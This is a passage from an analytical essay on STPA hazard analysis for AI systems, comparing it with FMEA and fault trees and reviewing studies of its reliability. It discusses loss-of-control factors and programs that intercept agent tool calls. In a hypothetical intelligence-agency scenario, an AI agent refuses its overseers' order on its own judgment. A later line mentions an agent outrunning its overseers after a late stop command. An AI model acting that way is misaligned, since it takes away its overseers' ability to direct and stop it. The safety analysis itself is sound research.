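In the earlier *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) applied the method to an internally deployed agent. The analysis found organisational and human causes, among others, but Mylius did not claim that only STPA could find them.

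Analysts who start each of these projects from scratch may overlook the same causes. To help with this, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) compiled a table of reasons why people might lose control of a system that contains AI, in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*. Analysts can use the table as prompts in steps 3 and 4. In STAMP every accident results from inadequate control, so "loss of control" here covers a missed alarm as well as the catastrophes that many AI safety researchers mean by the phrase.

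The table covers the simplest arrangement, in which people oversee a system with an AI inside it while it is in operation. Barrett and colleagues went round the control loop and asked what could go wrong at each point:

- **How the overseers decide.** They may lack clear safety rules because regulation lags behind the technology. They may know that they should switch the system off but depend on it too much to do so. They may relax a safeguard because no accident has happened yet, or simply be too slow.
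- **What the overseers believe.** They may overestimate or underestimate what the AI can do, be wrong about the goals it has learned, or fail to notice that conditions have changed since testing.
- **What the AI does.** It may act on only some of its instructions, or rank its goals differently from its designers.
- **What passes between them.** Commands and feedback may be late, missing or wrong.

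An analyst studying a particular system reads the table from effect to cause. Barrett and colleagues suggest that people who work on AI governance could read it from cause to effect, to see what a given property of AI might lead to.

The table lists general questions to ask about a system, not findings about a particular one. The hazard in every row is "System safety constraint X not met", and the analyst has to replace X with a specific constraint.

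Barrett and colleagues tried STPA on an invented case of an intelligence agency that uses an AI agent to read suspects' messages and flag plans for bombings. In one scenario, the overseers check samples of the agent's work but miscalculate its error rate, so they make the wrong correction. In another, approval and testing delay an update while the suspects adopt new code words. In a third, the overseers order the agent to flag every message that contains a certain term. The agent does not comply, because it has learned that the false alarms would overwhelm the staff. The overseers then force the change through, which makes a missed plot more likely. An analyst who assumed that obeying an order is always safe would overlook this scenario.

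The only loss listed is a bomb exploding in a crowded area. Because intrusion into innocent people's conversations is not listed as a loss, the analysis treats an agent that gives weight to privacy only as a danger.

Barrett and colleagues found the table straightforward to apply, but they were using their own table on their own example. They did not compare it with other methods and do not claim that it is complete. It does not cover malicious people or several agents working together, and it does not treat managers and regulators as controllers. Researchers could test the table by having analysts study the same system with and without it and comparing the scenarios they find.

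### From hazards to rules on tool calls

Most of the constraints so far are addressed to people, who may ignore them. In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026), Doshi, Hong and colleagues wanted constraints that a program could enforce on an AI agent. The agent acts by calling *tools*, programs that do things like search a database or send a message. A separate program can intercept each call and block it if it breaks a rule.

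Their example is an agent that resolves conflicts in a user's calendar. Its three tools list events, change an event and send an email. The user books a medical appointment that clashes with a work meeting, so the agent moves the meeting and emails a colleague to explain. Each tool works correctly, but the email reveals what the appointment is for.

Doshi and colleagues get from this problem to a rule in several steps:

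| Step | In the calendar example |
|---|---|
| Stakeholder and value | The user values privacy |
| Loss | Private information leaks |
| Dangerous behaviour | The agent puts private information in an email |
| Requirement | Emails must contain only essential details of the event, unless the user agrees to more |
| Rule | No email may contain data that is private to people other than its recipient |

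They do the same for the other people in a meeting, who value timely news, and derive the rule that the agent must email every attendee after each change to an event.

The table is a shortened form of STPA, because it has no control structure and does not go through the four types of unsafe control action (UCA). In the usual form, the UCA would be "the agent sends an email to a colleague when the email contains details of an event the colleague is not attending". Going through the other types would also have raised questions of timing, such as whether the agent emails people before the user has confirmed the change.

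The program that enforces the rules blocks some tool calls, requires others, allows safe ones without asking, and refers doubtful ones to the user. Doshi and colleagues hope this will spare users constant confirmation requests, which people soon approve without reading.

To apply the privacy rule, the program must be able to identify private data. Doshi and colleagues propose adding labels to the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. The labels would specify what a tool can do, how confidential its data are, and how far to trust its output. Anything the agent derives from private data would be treated as at least as private as the original.

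This can be very restrictive. Let $D$ be the set of events that influenced an email, and let $A(d)$ be the people attending event $d$. Unless the user makes an exception, the email may go to a recipient $r$ only if

$$r \in \bigcap_{d \in D} A(d),$$

which means that the recipient attends every one of those events. Suppose the agent has read both the medical appointment, which only the user attends, and a meeting between the user and Bob. If everything the agent has read counts as an influence, only the user may receive the email. Bob then cannot learn that his meeting has moved, although the other rule requires the agent to tell him. As with the fire on the moving train, both sending and not sending break a constraint.

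Doshi and colleagues suggest ways to resolve this conflict, such as hiding unrelated events from the agent before it writes the email, or using approved templates. Explicit rules make these decisions easier because the designers can see the conflict before an agent has to improvise.

Doshi and colleagues tested the idea in a formal model but not on a working agent. They described the tools, messages and labels in Alloy, a modelling language whose software searches every sequence of steps up to a fixed length. The search quickly found a sequence that leaked private data when the rules were absent, but found no violations once they were added, and the agent could still reschedule an event and email the participants safely. The result holds for the modelled tools and for sequences within the length limit. It also assumes that the labels are correct. If someone labels a private detail public,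 a program that enforces the rule perfectly will still send it out.

Doshi and colleagues still planned to build the program that would intercept real calls and to test how often it would interrupt users. Their two rules don't cover other dangers they mention, such as deleting a critical event. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), no current system can reliably extend checks on single actions to make a whole task safe at scale. A hazard analysis can help a designer decide which rules a task needs, but nobody has yet shown that the two rules from this analysis work in daily use.

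### Mapping a welfare algorithm with outsiders

In the studies so far, analysts decided what to put in the control structure. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, De Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) asked other people to help draw it. They studied Avola, a program that a Dutch municipality uses to assess welfare claims. Avola applies written law as a set of rules and does not learn from data. A caseworker sees its recommendation and makes the final decision.

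The municipality describes Avola in a public register of its algorithms. De Troya and colleagues wanted to know whether outsiders could learn enough from the register to understand how the system could go wrong. They worked with eight people: four municipal employees, two members of an ombudsman's staff (who investigate citizens' complaints) and two people from civil society organisations. Six of the eight took part in three-hour mapping workshops. They received a draft map and a worksheet, and added whatever they thought was missing. The researchers merged the six maps into one and carried out the STPA themselves.

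Each group extended the map with what it knew. The municipal employees filled in the political chain of command, from the aldermen who commission the system up to the national parliament. The civil society staff added routes for complaints, including the courts and the data protection authority, and asked whether the risk assessments still applied to the current version of the software. The ombudsman's staff added the least. One observed that the contact between citizen and caseworker was "the only human connection" on the map. The staff's work starts from what happened to a person, and they doubted that a diagram of the system would help them much.

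The published extract of the analysis has three losses: people are denied benefits, the system's performance gets worse, and people cannot contest a decision. Four loss scenarios follow a wrong decision through the system:

1. Avola uses out-of-date information about a citizen. The caseworker trusts the recommendation because it seems only to apply the law, and wrongly refuses the claim.
2. The citizen complains, and the complaint goes to the caseworker responsible for the case. Nobody combines the complaints to look for a pattern, so the developer never hears of the error.
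3. The citizen turns to the ombudsman. The municipality's assessment mentions legal tests of the software but does not describe them, so the ombudsman cannot check whether Avola applies the law correctly.
4. Civil society groups consider going to court but cannot get the technical evidence they need.

The second scenario shows why it helps to draw feedback separately from the people who receive it. Even if everyone follows the complaints procedure, the information reaches only someone who can correct a single decision but not the program. The constraint is that someone must analyse complaints as a set and have the authority to request a change to the program.

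Some entries do not follow the method's rules. "Ombudsman unable to respond to citizen complaint" is listed as an unsafe control action, but it describes an outcome. A more useful version would be "the municipality does not provide test results when the ombudsman is investigating a complaint", because it identifies who has to act.

De Troya and colleagues conclude that they could not have identified these hazards from the register alone. This seems right, because the register records only that the municipality has carried out its impact assessments, not what they found. The researchers obtained one of the assessments, which gave no error rate for Avola. The municipality had written that errors were "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. The researchers found no evidence of rights violations in the document, but citizens who see only a "yes" in the register may assume that someone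 has measured the errors.

An STPA could give the same false reassurance. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), a paper on what AI developers could learn from industrial disasters, warns that the more detailed such an analysis is, the more easily people may mistake passing it for being safe. A register that recorded only that an STPA had been done would be no more informative than the present one.

It is less clear how much the workshops contributed, because the researchers also had interviews, internal documents and earlier research on how people defer to software, and they did not run a second STPA without the participants' maps for comparison. The scenarios are hypothetical, and the study does not show that Avola has caused anyone to lose benefits. No caseworkers or benefit claimants took part. A member of a civil society organisation suggested that caseworkers may feel too rushed to disagree with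 Avola, and a few interviews with caseworkers could have tested this.

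## Does STPA find interaction failures that component-based methods miss?

Most of the studies of AI products and companies used only STPA, so they can't show what another method would have missed. In the coding-agent study, for example, few of the causes were component failures, but nobody carried out an FMEA of the same company. An FMEA might have found many of the same causes.

According to *STPA Primer*, an introduction to the method, the causes STPA identifies are "a superset of those identified by other techniques". The claim rests partly on data and partly on theory. STAMP counts component failures among the ways control can become inadequate, so an STPA can include any failure that an FMEA could list, but this doesn't guarantee that an analyst will find it. At the refund shop, the fault tree produced pairs of failures automatically, while an analyst using STPA would have had to notice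 them.

### A fair test

To test the claim, researchers would need a system that has already had failures, and analysts who don't know about them. They would first classify each failure as a component failure or an interaction failure. Several teams would then use each method, working independently with the same documents and the same number of hours. Judges who did not know which method a team had used would compare its list of possible failures with the ones that had happened.

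Each condition rules out another explanation for the result. If one team has more time, it will probably find more dangers whatever its method. If the same person carries out both analyses, ideas from the first will affect the second. Without real failures to compare against, researchers can only count the dangers each method lists, and most of the dangers on a long list may never occur.

The judges would also have to be strict about what counts as finding a failure, because a finding like "the software behaves unexpectedly" fits almost any accident but would not have helped anyone prevent one.

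### One image generator, two methods

*Beyond the ML Model* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) applied both FMEA and STPA to an image generator that a filmmaker uses for storyboards, at three stages: preparing the training data, combining the image model with its filters, and using the finished product. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each of the six analyses, using the same interviews and workshops for all of them, and three co-authors commented.

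For the first stage, the FMEA covered six filtering steps taken from a public description of the training data for Parti, a Google image model. Each step removes something, such as private information or non-English text. The analysts considered whether each filter might not work at all, remove too little, remove too much, or do something unintended. The STPA started instead from losses, such as the loss of creativity, diversity or reputation, and its control structure contained two teams and the filtering software.

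| Stage | Failure modes (FMEA) | Unsafe control actions (STPA) |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model and filters | 14 | 16 |
| Using the product | 11 | 9 |
| Total | 47 | 47 |

The equal totals prove little. Neither set of lists was meant to be exhaustive. In the first stage, the STPA covered only four of the six control actions, and in the last stage, the FMEA covered only three of the seven steps in the filmmaker's work. The entries also differ in kind, since one failure mode, such as "the filter catches too little", could correspond to several unsafe control actions in different contexts. And someone who spends equal time on two lists may well end up with lists of similar length.

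The content of the lists is more informative. Both methods revealed that a filter for non-English text might remove new English words, or words that only certain social groups use. The model would then never learn those words, and artists from those groups might find the product useless. Rismani and colleagues knew of no earlier discussion of this problem, but finding it did not require STPA.

STPA also found problems between the teams. The filter requirements came late, and the product team got no feedback from the filter on finished images. The missing feedback is clearly an interaction failure, because one team can tune the filter well and the other can tune the model well without either learning how the two work together. The late requirements are harder to classify. They are a component failure if the team missed a deadline, but an interaction failure if nobody set one.

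The FMEA came close to finding the same thing. One of its rows gives the cause of a failure as "No requirement to filter data for sensitive data". The analyst had identified a missing requirement but had not asked who should have supplied it and when. If the list of steps had begun with "receive the requirements", an ordinary FMEA would have covered requirements that arrive late or not at all.

The same is true of the client who commissions the film. Using STPA, Rismani and colleagues identified the danger that the client tells the filmmaker too late what the film should contain. Their FMEA did not include this danger, but it covered only the steps from entering a prompt to choosing an image, which do not involve the client. The difference therefore comes at least partly from the scope they chose for the FMEA.

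FMEA was better at examining individual steps. For example, it drew attention to a filter that works on English prompts but misses Arabic written in Latin letters. Each row also included a way to detect the failure, and the analyst scored the failure's severity, likelihood and difficulty of detection. The team could use these scores to decide what to fix first. Rismani and colleagues suggest that the people who run a particular process do the FMEA, and that people with a view of the whole system do the STPA. They would start the STPA earlier, because changing how the parts of a system work together is often harder than changing one of the parts.

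In this comparison, the team applied both methods to the same system with equal effort, which meets two of the conditions for a fair test. But the same person led both analyses, and the team checked the results only against published research. Nobody on the team had ten years' experience in safety engineering, so experts might have done better with either method.

### Twenty-one students in Stuttgart

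Abdulkhaleq and Wagner (2015), in *A Controlled Experiment for the Empirical Evaluation of Safety Analysis Techniques*, compared fault trees, FMEA and STPA with the help of 21 students at the University of Stuttgart. Sixteen were studying for a master's degree and five for a bachelor's. They had some experience with software in machines but little with safety analysis. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner assigned them at random to three groups of seven, A, B and C. Each group used each method once and studied each system once:

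| System | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train doors (simple) | C | B | A |
| Anti-lock brakes (medium) | B | A | C |
| Aircraft collision avoidance (complex) | A | C | B |

This arrangement stops a strong group or an easy system from favouring one method. The students had two hours of training in each method, then up to two hours to write safety requirements for the software. At the end of each session, the group combined its members' requirements into one list. On average, the results were:

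| Measure | Fault tree | FMEA | STPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Recall" | 0.231 | 0.326 | 0.443 |
| Coverage of types of requirement | 0.400 | 0.633 | 0.700 |
| Time in minutes | 88 | 94 | 116 |

Abdulkhaleq and Wagner conclude that STPA was more effective than FMEA (*p* = 0.021) and fault trees (*p* = 0.001), and that FMEA was more effective than fault trees (*p* = 0.044). Here *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if the methods did not differ. STPA also took longer than FMEA (*p* = 0.006) and fault trees (*p* = 0.002). The students found the three methods about equally easy to understand and use.

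"Recall" usually means the share of the true answers that someone finds. Nobody knew the true answers in this experiment, so Abdulkhaleq and Wagner divided the number of requirements from each method by the total from all three. The three averages add up to exactly 1, so either no two methods ever produced the same requirement or the total counts duplicates more than once.

The three groups studying train doors very likely wrote down some of the same requirements. If they had none in common, STPA missed more than half of what the students found, and the claim that it finds everything the other methods find is false. If the total includes duplicates, "recall" is only each method's share of the entries and can't test that claim.

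Coverage is a better measure, because a duplicate adds no new type. The average STPA group covered 70% of the types of requirement that appeared in the experiment. Other groups found the remaining 30%, although some of those types may not have applied to the STPA group's system. STPA led FMEA by seven percentage points, less than the typical variation between groups using the same method. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner also took their list of types partly from Leveson's own classification of control flaws, which may have helped STPA.

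The groups using STPA produced 36% more requirements than the groups using FMEA but took 23% longer, so they produced only about 10% more per minute. However, they used almost all of the two hours and might have found more with extra time. These figures come from nine group sessions, three for each method.

The experiment is good evidence that STPA helps beginners write more requirements. But Abdulkhaleq and Wagner did not count how many of the extra requirements concerned interactions, and without real accidents to compare against, they could not check whether those requirements mattered.

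### Aviation authorities and the 737 MAX

*Evaluation of System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) for Improving Aviation Safety* (Thomas and Van Houdt, 2024) describes a larger evaluation for the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the American aviation regulator. About 20 experts from the FAA, the European and Brazilian regulators, the International Civil Aviation Organization and NASA learned the method and tried it out. More than 80% of them had worked in aircraft certification and safety assessment.

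The experts used STPA on real systems that other teams had already analysed with the standard methods. They then compared both sets of findings with safety problems discovered in operation, which neither group had known about. Thomas and Van Houdt report that the experts found real flaws that the earlier teams had overlooked.

This design has real failures to check against, which the student experiment and the image-generator study lacked, and different people carried out the two sets of analyses. But STPA came second, and people who take a fresh look at a finished system will often find something new with any method. No other group took a second look with FMEA. Thomas and Van Houdt also don't say how many flaws the experts found or missed, or how many hours they spent. Thomas co-wrote the STPA handbook, so he was helping to evaluate his own method.

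Most of the other findings are opinions from a survey. On every question, more than two-thirds of those who answered agreed. Everyone who answered thought STPA was a stronger way to identify important assumptions about people and automation.

Most also believed that STPA would have caught the Boeing 737 MAX's problems more reliably than current practice. Two of these aircraft crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor reading caused automatic software to push the nose down repeatedly, and the pilots could not regain control.

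The experts gave this opinion after investigators had explained the crashes in detail. With STPA it is easy to write "the software pushes the nose down when the aircraft is not about to stall", but also easy to overestimate how obvious this would have been beforehand. Some of those who answered had missed part of the discussion of the accidents. Thomas and Van Houdt say that some regulators and industry groups used STPA to identify the aircraft's weaknesses before they received the investigators' findings. That would be better evidence, but Thomas and Van Houdt don't describe those analyses, and the groups would still have known that the aircraft had crashed.

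The 737 MAX is also an awkward example of an interaction failure, because the sequence began with a bad sensor reading, which has an obvious row in an FMEA. It was harder to foresee what the software would do with the reading and how pilots would respond. Designers had expected pilots to recognise the problem and correct it quickly. STPA requires the analyst to consider what the pilots would believe at that moment, whereas in an FMEA it is easier to write "pilot corrects" and move on.

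### A cooling system, a drone and an engine

Thomas and Van Houdt also summarise 60 published uses and evaluations of STPA in aviation and related fields. Nearly all the summaries are favourable, but most come from the annual workshop for people who use the method, where someone who tried STPA and found nothing new would have less reason to give a talk. Three of the cases deserve more attention because they compare STPA's findings with those of other methods or with later events.

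The cooling system study comes closest to a fair test. Separate teams of professionals used STPA, fault trees or FMEA on a cooling system with automatic controls and human operators. The system had already had serious incidents, which the teams did not know about. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, only STPA revealed the critical design flaws behind the incidents. These included automation that was dangerous in certain situations, unstated assumptions about the operators and the environment, and flawed procedures.

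Several of these flaws are interaction failures, as the superset claim predicts. But the summary omits the number of teams, the hours they worked and the rules for deciding whether a team had found a flaw. If there was only one team for each method, an unusually good STPA team could explain the result. The account also comes from Thomas, who presented the study himself in 2020.

**The drone.** Separate teams of experts used STPA and Functional Hazard Analysis (FHA) on a drone that detects and avoids other aircraft. An FHA lists the functions of an aircraft and considers what would happen if each one was lost or went wrong. The comparison covered nine kinds of unsafe coordination between controllers. In five of them, which contained about 45% of the known scenarios, the FHA found nothing. In the other four, it missed 55% of the scenarios that STPA had found. Overall, it missed about three-quarters:

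$$0.45 + 0.55 \times 0.55 \approx 0.75$$

This result is weaker evidence than it seems, because the FHA team had little chance of winning. The comparison was part of a project to extend STPA to coordination problems, and at least part of the standard used to judge the two methods came from STPA's own findings. FHA is also only the first stage of the usual aircraft safety assessment, and the later stages, which use fault trees, FMEA and a search for common causes, might have found some of the missing scenarios. *A comparison of hazard analysis methods capability for safety requirements generation* also prefers STPA to FHA for systems with a lot of software, but it compares their procedures and the requirements they produce.

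Fletcher, an engineer at Rolls-Royce, used STPA on an engine control system for large aircraft. The company had already analysed the system with the standard methods and flown it for two years. Using STPA, Fletcher found a *common-mode failure* (one cause that defeats several protections at once) and 30 other causes of unsafe behaviour. The company had to make several late changes to the design.

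Other aircraft had control systems with the same purpose, which the FAA had approved without an STPA. Twice, such a system unexpectedly shut down both engines. Thomas and Van Houdt write that this happened "in exactly the way STPA predicted" years earlier. After the second event, changes to the software and the pilots' procedures matched the solutions in the earlier analysis.

This is the strongest evidence of the three that STPA can identify a danger before it causes harm, because Fletcher presented the analysis before the shutdowns. However, the shutdowns happened in similar but not identical systems, and Thomas and Van Houdt judged how well the prediction matched. The case is weaker evidence that the other methods cannot identify such dangers, because the common-mode failure broke an existing rule about single failures. The standard methods should therefore have caught it, but a professional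 team using them missed it.

Mylius cites a similar result from software, a pilot study at Google in which two engineers worked part-time for five months on an STPA of a service's reliability. They found defects that, if fixed at the start, "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". The incidents were real, but Mylius doesn't compare these findings with what two engineers could have found by another method in the same time.

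### The methods in a nuclear power plant

The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), which does research for the electricity industry, studied several methods for analysing digital control systems. Thomas's slides, *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis*, mention an EPRI "blind study" of a nuclear plant's high-pressure coolant injection system, which supplies water to the reactor. The study was meant to find out which methods could identify an accident. It may be the same study as the cooling-system comparison, but the slides don't confirm this or include any results.

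Turner, Wheeler and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories, an American government laboratory, give more detail about the methods' strengths in *Assessment of Hazard Analysis Methods for Nuclear Power Cyber Security*. They considered how well the methods in EPRI's study would suit an analysis of cyber risks, but did not test them against known accidents. One of the methods was Hazard and Operability Analysis (HAZOP), in which analysts go through the parts of a process with a list of guide words, such as "more", "less" and "reverse", and ask how each part could deviate from its design.

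| Method | Well suited to | Less suited to |
|---|---|---|
| FMEA | Failures of single components | Complex interactions and timing |
| HAZOP | Deviations in individual parts | Combinations of failures and timing |
| Fault trees | Combinations of failures, including human error | Discovering the faults to put in the tree |
| STPA | Interactions and human responses | How single components fail |

Turner and colleagues write that STPA does not analyse single failures unless the analyst considers each feedback signal in isolation, which goes against the method's purpose. They would use FMEA for single failures. This does not fit the superset claim, because STPA has not found everything on its own if analysts need another method to find out how a component fails. Turner and colleagues also warn that going through every control action is tedious in a complex system.

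Turner and colleagues recommend both STPA and *purpose graph analysis* for interactions. Purpose graph analysis maps a system's measurements to its states and its processes to its goals. A study showing that STPA outperforms FMEA therefore does not show that STPA is the best method for finding interaction failures.

The comparisons that have published results meet the conditions for a fair test as follows. In every case, the methods covered the same system.

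| Comparison | Equal effort | Independent analysts | Known real failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image generator | Yes | No | No |
| Students | Same limit, but STPA took longer | Yes | No |
| Aviation workshops | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Cooling system | Unknown | Yes | Yes |
| Drone | Unknown | Yes | No |
| Engine control | No, STPA came second | Unclear | Later events in similar systems |

None of the studies meets every condition. Only two report the analysts' time, and neither of those includes real failures. The cooling-system study could be very good evidence if a fuller account showed that the teams had equal time and training.

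### What skilled analysts can do with the older methods

Defenders of component-based methods can reply that a good analyst would find more with them than these comparisons suggest. An engineer can include people, timing and common causes in an FMEA or a fault tree, and experienced engineers do.

Turner and colleagues describe a fault tree for a plant's circulating water system. It showed that any of eight pairs of faults in the digital controls would stop the system, and that other digital faults would stop it only in combination with a single human error. The fault tree therefore covered both people and software, and it identified the exact combinations, which an STPA might easily have left implicit.

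HAZOP can include timing too, although Turner and colleagues say it does not account for the timing of events. HAZOP teams often use guide words such as "early", "late", "before" and "after", which are close to the third type of unsafe control action in STPA. These words may not reveal a whole sequence of events, but they prompt the analyst to consider what happens if something comes too late.

The standard process for aircraft has a separate analysis for common causes. Researchers have also extended the older methods to machine learning. Qi and colleagues, who developed DeepSTPA, mention a hierarchical version of HAZOP made for the same purpose as DeepSTPA. They describe STPA only as "arguably more effective" for complex systems.

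This reply rebuts the claim that component-based methods cannot find interaction failures, but it is less convincing as a description of what usually happens. The professional engineers who analysed the engine control missed 31 causes of unsafe behaviour, even though their process included independent reviews. Abdulkhaleq and Wagner describe a similar comparison, in which Leveson and others compared the standard aircraft process with STPA, using wheel brakes as the example. The hazards that the standard process omitted mainly concerned software, people and operations.

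The older formats may also have limits. Engineers at Bell, a helicopter manufacturer, planned to add what they had learned from STPA to their existing analyses. According to Thomas and Van Houdt, they found that standard processes such as FHA could not represent some complex behaviours the engineers already knew about, a problem that a better format might have solved but more skill would not.

But STPA depends on skill as well. Thomas and Van Houdt recommend a facilitator who has typically spent years leading large, successful STPA projects, and they warn that success is limited without one. If a study compares an expert-led STPA with a routine FMEA, the expert may account for much of the difference. Supporters of FMEA, STPA or any other method can also explain away bad results by saying that the analyst or facilitator wasn't skilled enough.

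A fair test would give both sides the same training. The student experiment did, and the gap between STPA and FMEA was fairly small, at least in coverage. This is evidence against the idea that STPA's procedure alone produces a large advantage. But the gap may also have been small because the training was short and beginners could not explore many loss scenarios in two hours.

STPA found similar kinds of additional problems across the comparisons. In the image generator, these were late requirements and missing feedback between teams. In the aviation cases, they were mostly software acting dangerously in a particular situation and wrong assumptions about what people would do. This pattern is more persuasive than any of the totals because it appears both in studies by STPA's developers and in one by researchers who did not invent it. We would also expect this pattern, since STPA requires analysts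 to consider timing, feedback and beliefs for every decision.

There is much less evidence about what STPA misses. None of these comparisons reports a specific hazard that FMEA, HAZOP or a fault tree found and STPA did not. The closest evidence comes from the student experiment, where the average STPA group missed three in ten types of requirement. But the lack of examples does not show that such hazards are rare, because most of the researchers set out to learn what STPA could add and had little reason to look for what it missed.

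Many companies can use STPA alongside traditional component-based methods. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) describes how Waymo, which runs driverless cars, used fault trees, FMEA and STPA together, along with its own method for the software that controls the cars' behaviour. Waymo thought that STPA "may be better able" than the traditional methods to spot dangerous interactions, but it kept using those methods too.

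### How far the evidence applies to reverse stress tests

None of these studies compares STPA with a reverse stress test, on an AI system or any other system. The results for FMEA and fault trees can only partly replace such a comparison.

Fault trees are the closest substitute for a component-based reverse stress test, since both start with a loss and search backwards for combinations of component failures. They did worst in the student experiment, so working backwards from a loss does not seem to be enough unless the analyst also has good questions to ask along the way. But the students had only just learned to draw fault trees and were using them to write software requirements, which is not the main purpose of a fault tree.

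In the FMEA of the image generator, the list of steps left out the handover between two teams, and the analyst did not find the delay there. A component-based reverse stress test with the same list would probably have missed it too. Adding handovers to the list might be enough to fix this, but nobody has tested whether that would remove most of STPA's advantage.

We can learn little about shocks from this evidence. In a reverse stress test, an analyst can ask how far something, such as the number of refunds at the online shop, has to change before the system fails. FMEA and fault trees don't normally include this search, so we can't tell from their results how often it would uncover an overloaded reviewer or a queue that grows without limit. A reverse stress test might do better than either of them, particularly for failures that depend on volume or speed. A poor result for a list of components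 also isn't evidence against the fuller tests that bank supervisors ask for.

FMEA and fault trees might be less useful for AI than for brakes and engine controls, because it is often unclear whether a trained model has failed. This could increase STPA's advantage. But STPA is also harder to apply when nobody can say in which situations the model will act dangerously, as the attempts to analyse the inside of neural networks showed.

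A company could test this on an AI product that has been in use for a year or two. It would withhold the record of incidents and complaints from the teams taking part, and have one set use STPA and another use a reverse stress test for the same number of hours. A third set could discuss what might go wrong without any formal method. If the third set found as many of the real incidents as the others, the benefit would come from giving people time to think about the system, and the choice of method would matter much less.

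## How repeatable, complete and costly is an STPA, and can language models do the work?

Comparisons of STPA with older methods often rest on one analysis per method, so it matters whether a second team would have reached the same results. *Reliability* is agreement between analysts, or between one analyst's results on different days, while *validity* is agreement with the truth or a stand-in for it, such as an expert's analysis. Reliable results can still be wrong. If five teams studied the refund shop and all assumed that the reviewer checks everything the filter flags, their results would be very reliable but would all miss the backlog.

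### Thirty analysts and a fatal collision

*Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2023) is a detailed test of three methods, including Causal Analysis based on Systems Theory (CAST), STPA's sister method for analysing past accidents. Thirty people who work in safety or human factors analysed the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber self-driving car in Arizona in 2018. Each person spent an hour on the case with each method and repeated all three analyses four weeks later, for a total of 180 hours across the group.

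For CAST, the researchers gave the analysts a list of 17 factors that had contributed to the collision and a finished control structure with 14 control and feedback links. Each analyst assigned every factor to a link, then chose the type of control or feedback failure from a fixed list.

The scoring takes some explaining. Suppose two analysts put ten of the 17 factors on the same link. Those are ten hits ($H$). Each of the other seven factors counts as both a miss ($M$) and a false alarm ($FA$), because each analyst chose a link that the other did not. The 214 remaining combinations of factor and link, which neither analyst chose, are correct rejections ($CR$). The false alarm rate is then 7 out of 221, or 3%, which sounds excellent for two people who disagree about seven factors in 17. The researchers therefore also used a correlation that takes all four numbers into account:

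$$\frac{H \cdot CR - FA \cdot M}{\sqrt{(H+FA)(H+M)(CR+FA)(CR+M)}} = \frac{10 \cdot 214 - 7 \cdot 7}{17 \cdot 221} \approx 0.56$$

A score of 1 means that the two analyses are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The researchers count 0.8 as strong. None of the three methods came close:

| Method | Agreement with own earlier analysis (mean) | Agreement with other analysts (median) |
|---|---|---|
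| CAST | 0.47 | 0.49 |
| AcciMap | 0.49 | 0.31 |
| AcciNet | 0.48 | 0.34 |

(AcciMap sorts causes by level, from equipment up to government, and links them. AcciNet starts from a network of tasks.)

With CAST, the average analyst put 66% of the factors on the same link as four weeks earlier, but classified only 43% of them the same way. Agreement between different analysts was significantly higher with CAST than with the other two methods. However, this part of the test used only the ten analysts with the most suitable experience, and just 14 of its 90 comparisons reached 80% agreement on where the factors belonged.

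Experts might do better. Only two of the 30 participants rated their own expertise in CAST above "low", and the group had about six hours of training for all three methods together. Leveson (2026), in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention*, similarly complains that in published comparisons of STPA and HAZOP, the HAZOP teams are usually experts and the STPA teams often are not. But the 30 participants had an easier task than a real STPA, because they did not have to draw the control structure or think of the causes. The researchers acknowledge that agreement would have been lower if they had.

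The same research group also tested STPA itself, alongside two other risk assessment methods. STPA produced the longest list of risks, but its reliability and validity were again only weak to moderate, and the differences between the methods were not statistically significant.

### What counts as the right answer?

Validity is harder to measure, because somebody has to decide what the truth is. *Four studies, two methods, one accident* (Filho, Jun and Waterson, 2018) compared four analyses of the sinking of the South Korean ferry Sewol. Analysts who used STAMP agreed on 65% of the causes, compared with 38% for those who used AcciMap. The study also reported a validity of 8%, which it measured as the overlap between the causes found with one method and those found with the other. The low overlap shows that the methods led analysts to different causes, but it doesn't show which causes were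 real.

Other researchers use an expert's analysis as the standard. *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (Hulme, Stanton and colleagues) found that practitioners' results with CAST, AcciMap and AcciNet correlated only weakly to moderately with experts' results. *Using systems thinking-based risk assessment methods to assess hazardous manual tasks* (McCormack, Read and colleagues, 2023) compared four methods with a benchmark analysis of a fictional workplace, and STPA came closest, ahead of FRAM and two others. However, each method had only one analyst, so STPA may have come first because its analyst was the best of the four.

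An expert's list can be incomplete too. In *Testing the validity of the Networked Hazard Analysis and Risk Management System*, Dallat and Salmon studied a rival method and asked specialists to review the "false alarms", which were risks that participants had listed but that were missing from the benchmark. The specialists thought some might be real. Individual participants did poorly against the benchmark, but pooling each group's analyses improved the results significantly.

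An easy precaution is therefore to have several people work separately before they merge their lists. If three analysts work independently and each has an even chance of spotting a danger, the chance that at least one of them spots it is seven in eight. *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* warns that pooling unreliable analyses also collects more false alarms. In a hazard analysis, the extra false alarms seem worth accepting, up to a point, to avoid leaving a danger off the list altogether, because a team can discard a false alarm after a short discussion.

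Supporters of STPA can reply that it is meant to organise people's judgements and make them visible to others, not to be a measuring instrument. Leveson and Thomas's *STPA Handbook* lists traceability among the method's main advantages, and this claim has some merit. Because the analysts in the coding-agent study published their links, an outsider can see that one is missing between the late stop command and the agent that outruns its overseers. A risk score alone would not have revealed the mistake.

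But if one person writes the STPA and a manager signs it without inspecting it, weak agreement between analysts means that the safety requirements depend heavily on who wrote it. Inspection is also less effective at finding omissions. A reviewer can dispute an entry in the table of unsafe control actions, but is much less likely to notice a controller that the analyst never drew.

### The catalyst that nobody retested

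According to the *STPA Handbook*, including software and human operators ensures that an analysis covers "all potential causal factors in losses". This claim is too strong, because the analyst decides what goes in the diagram.

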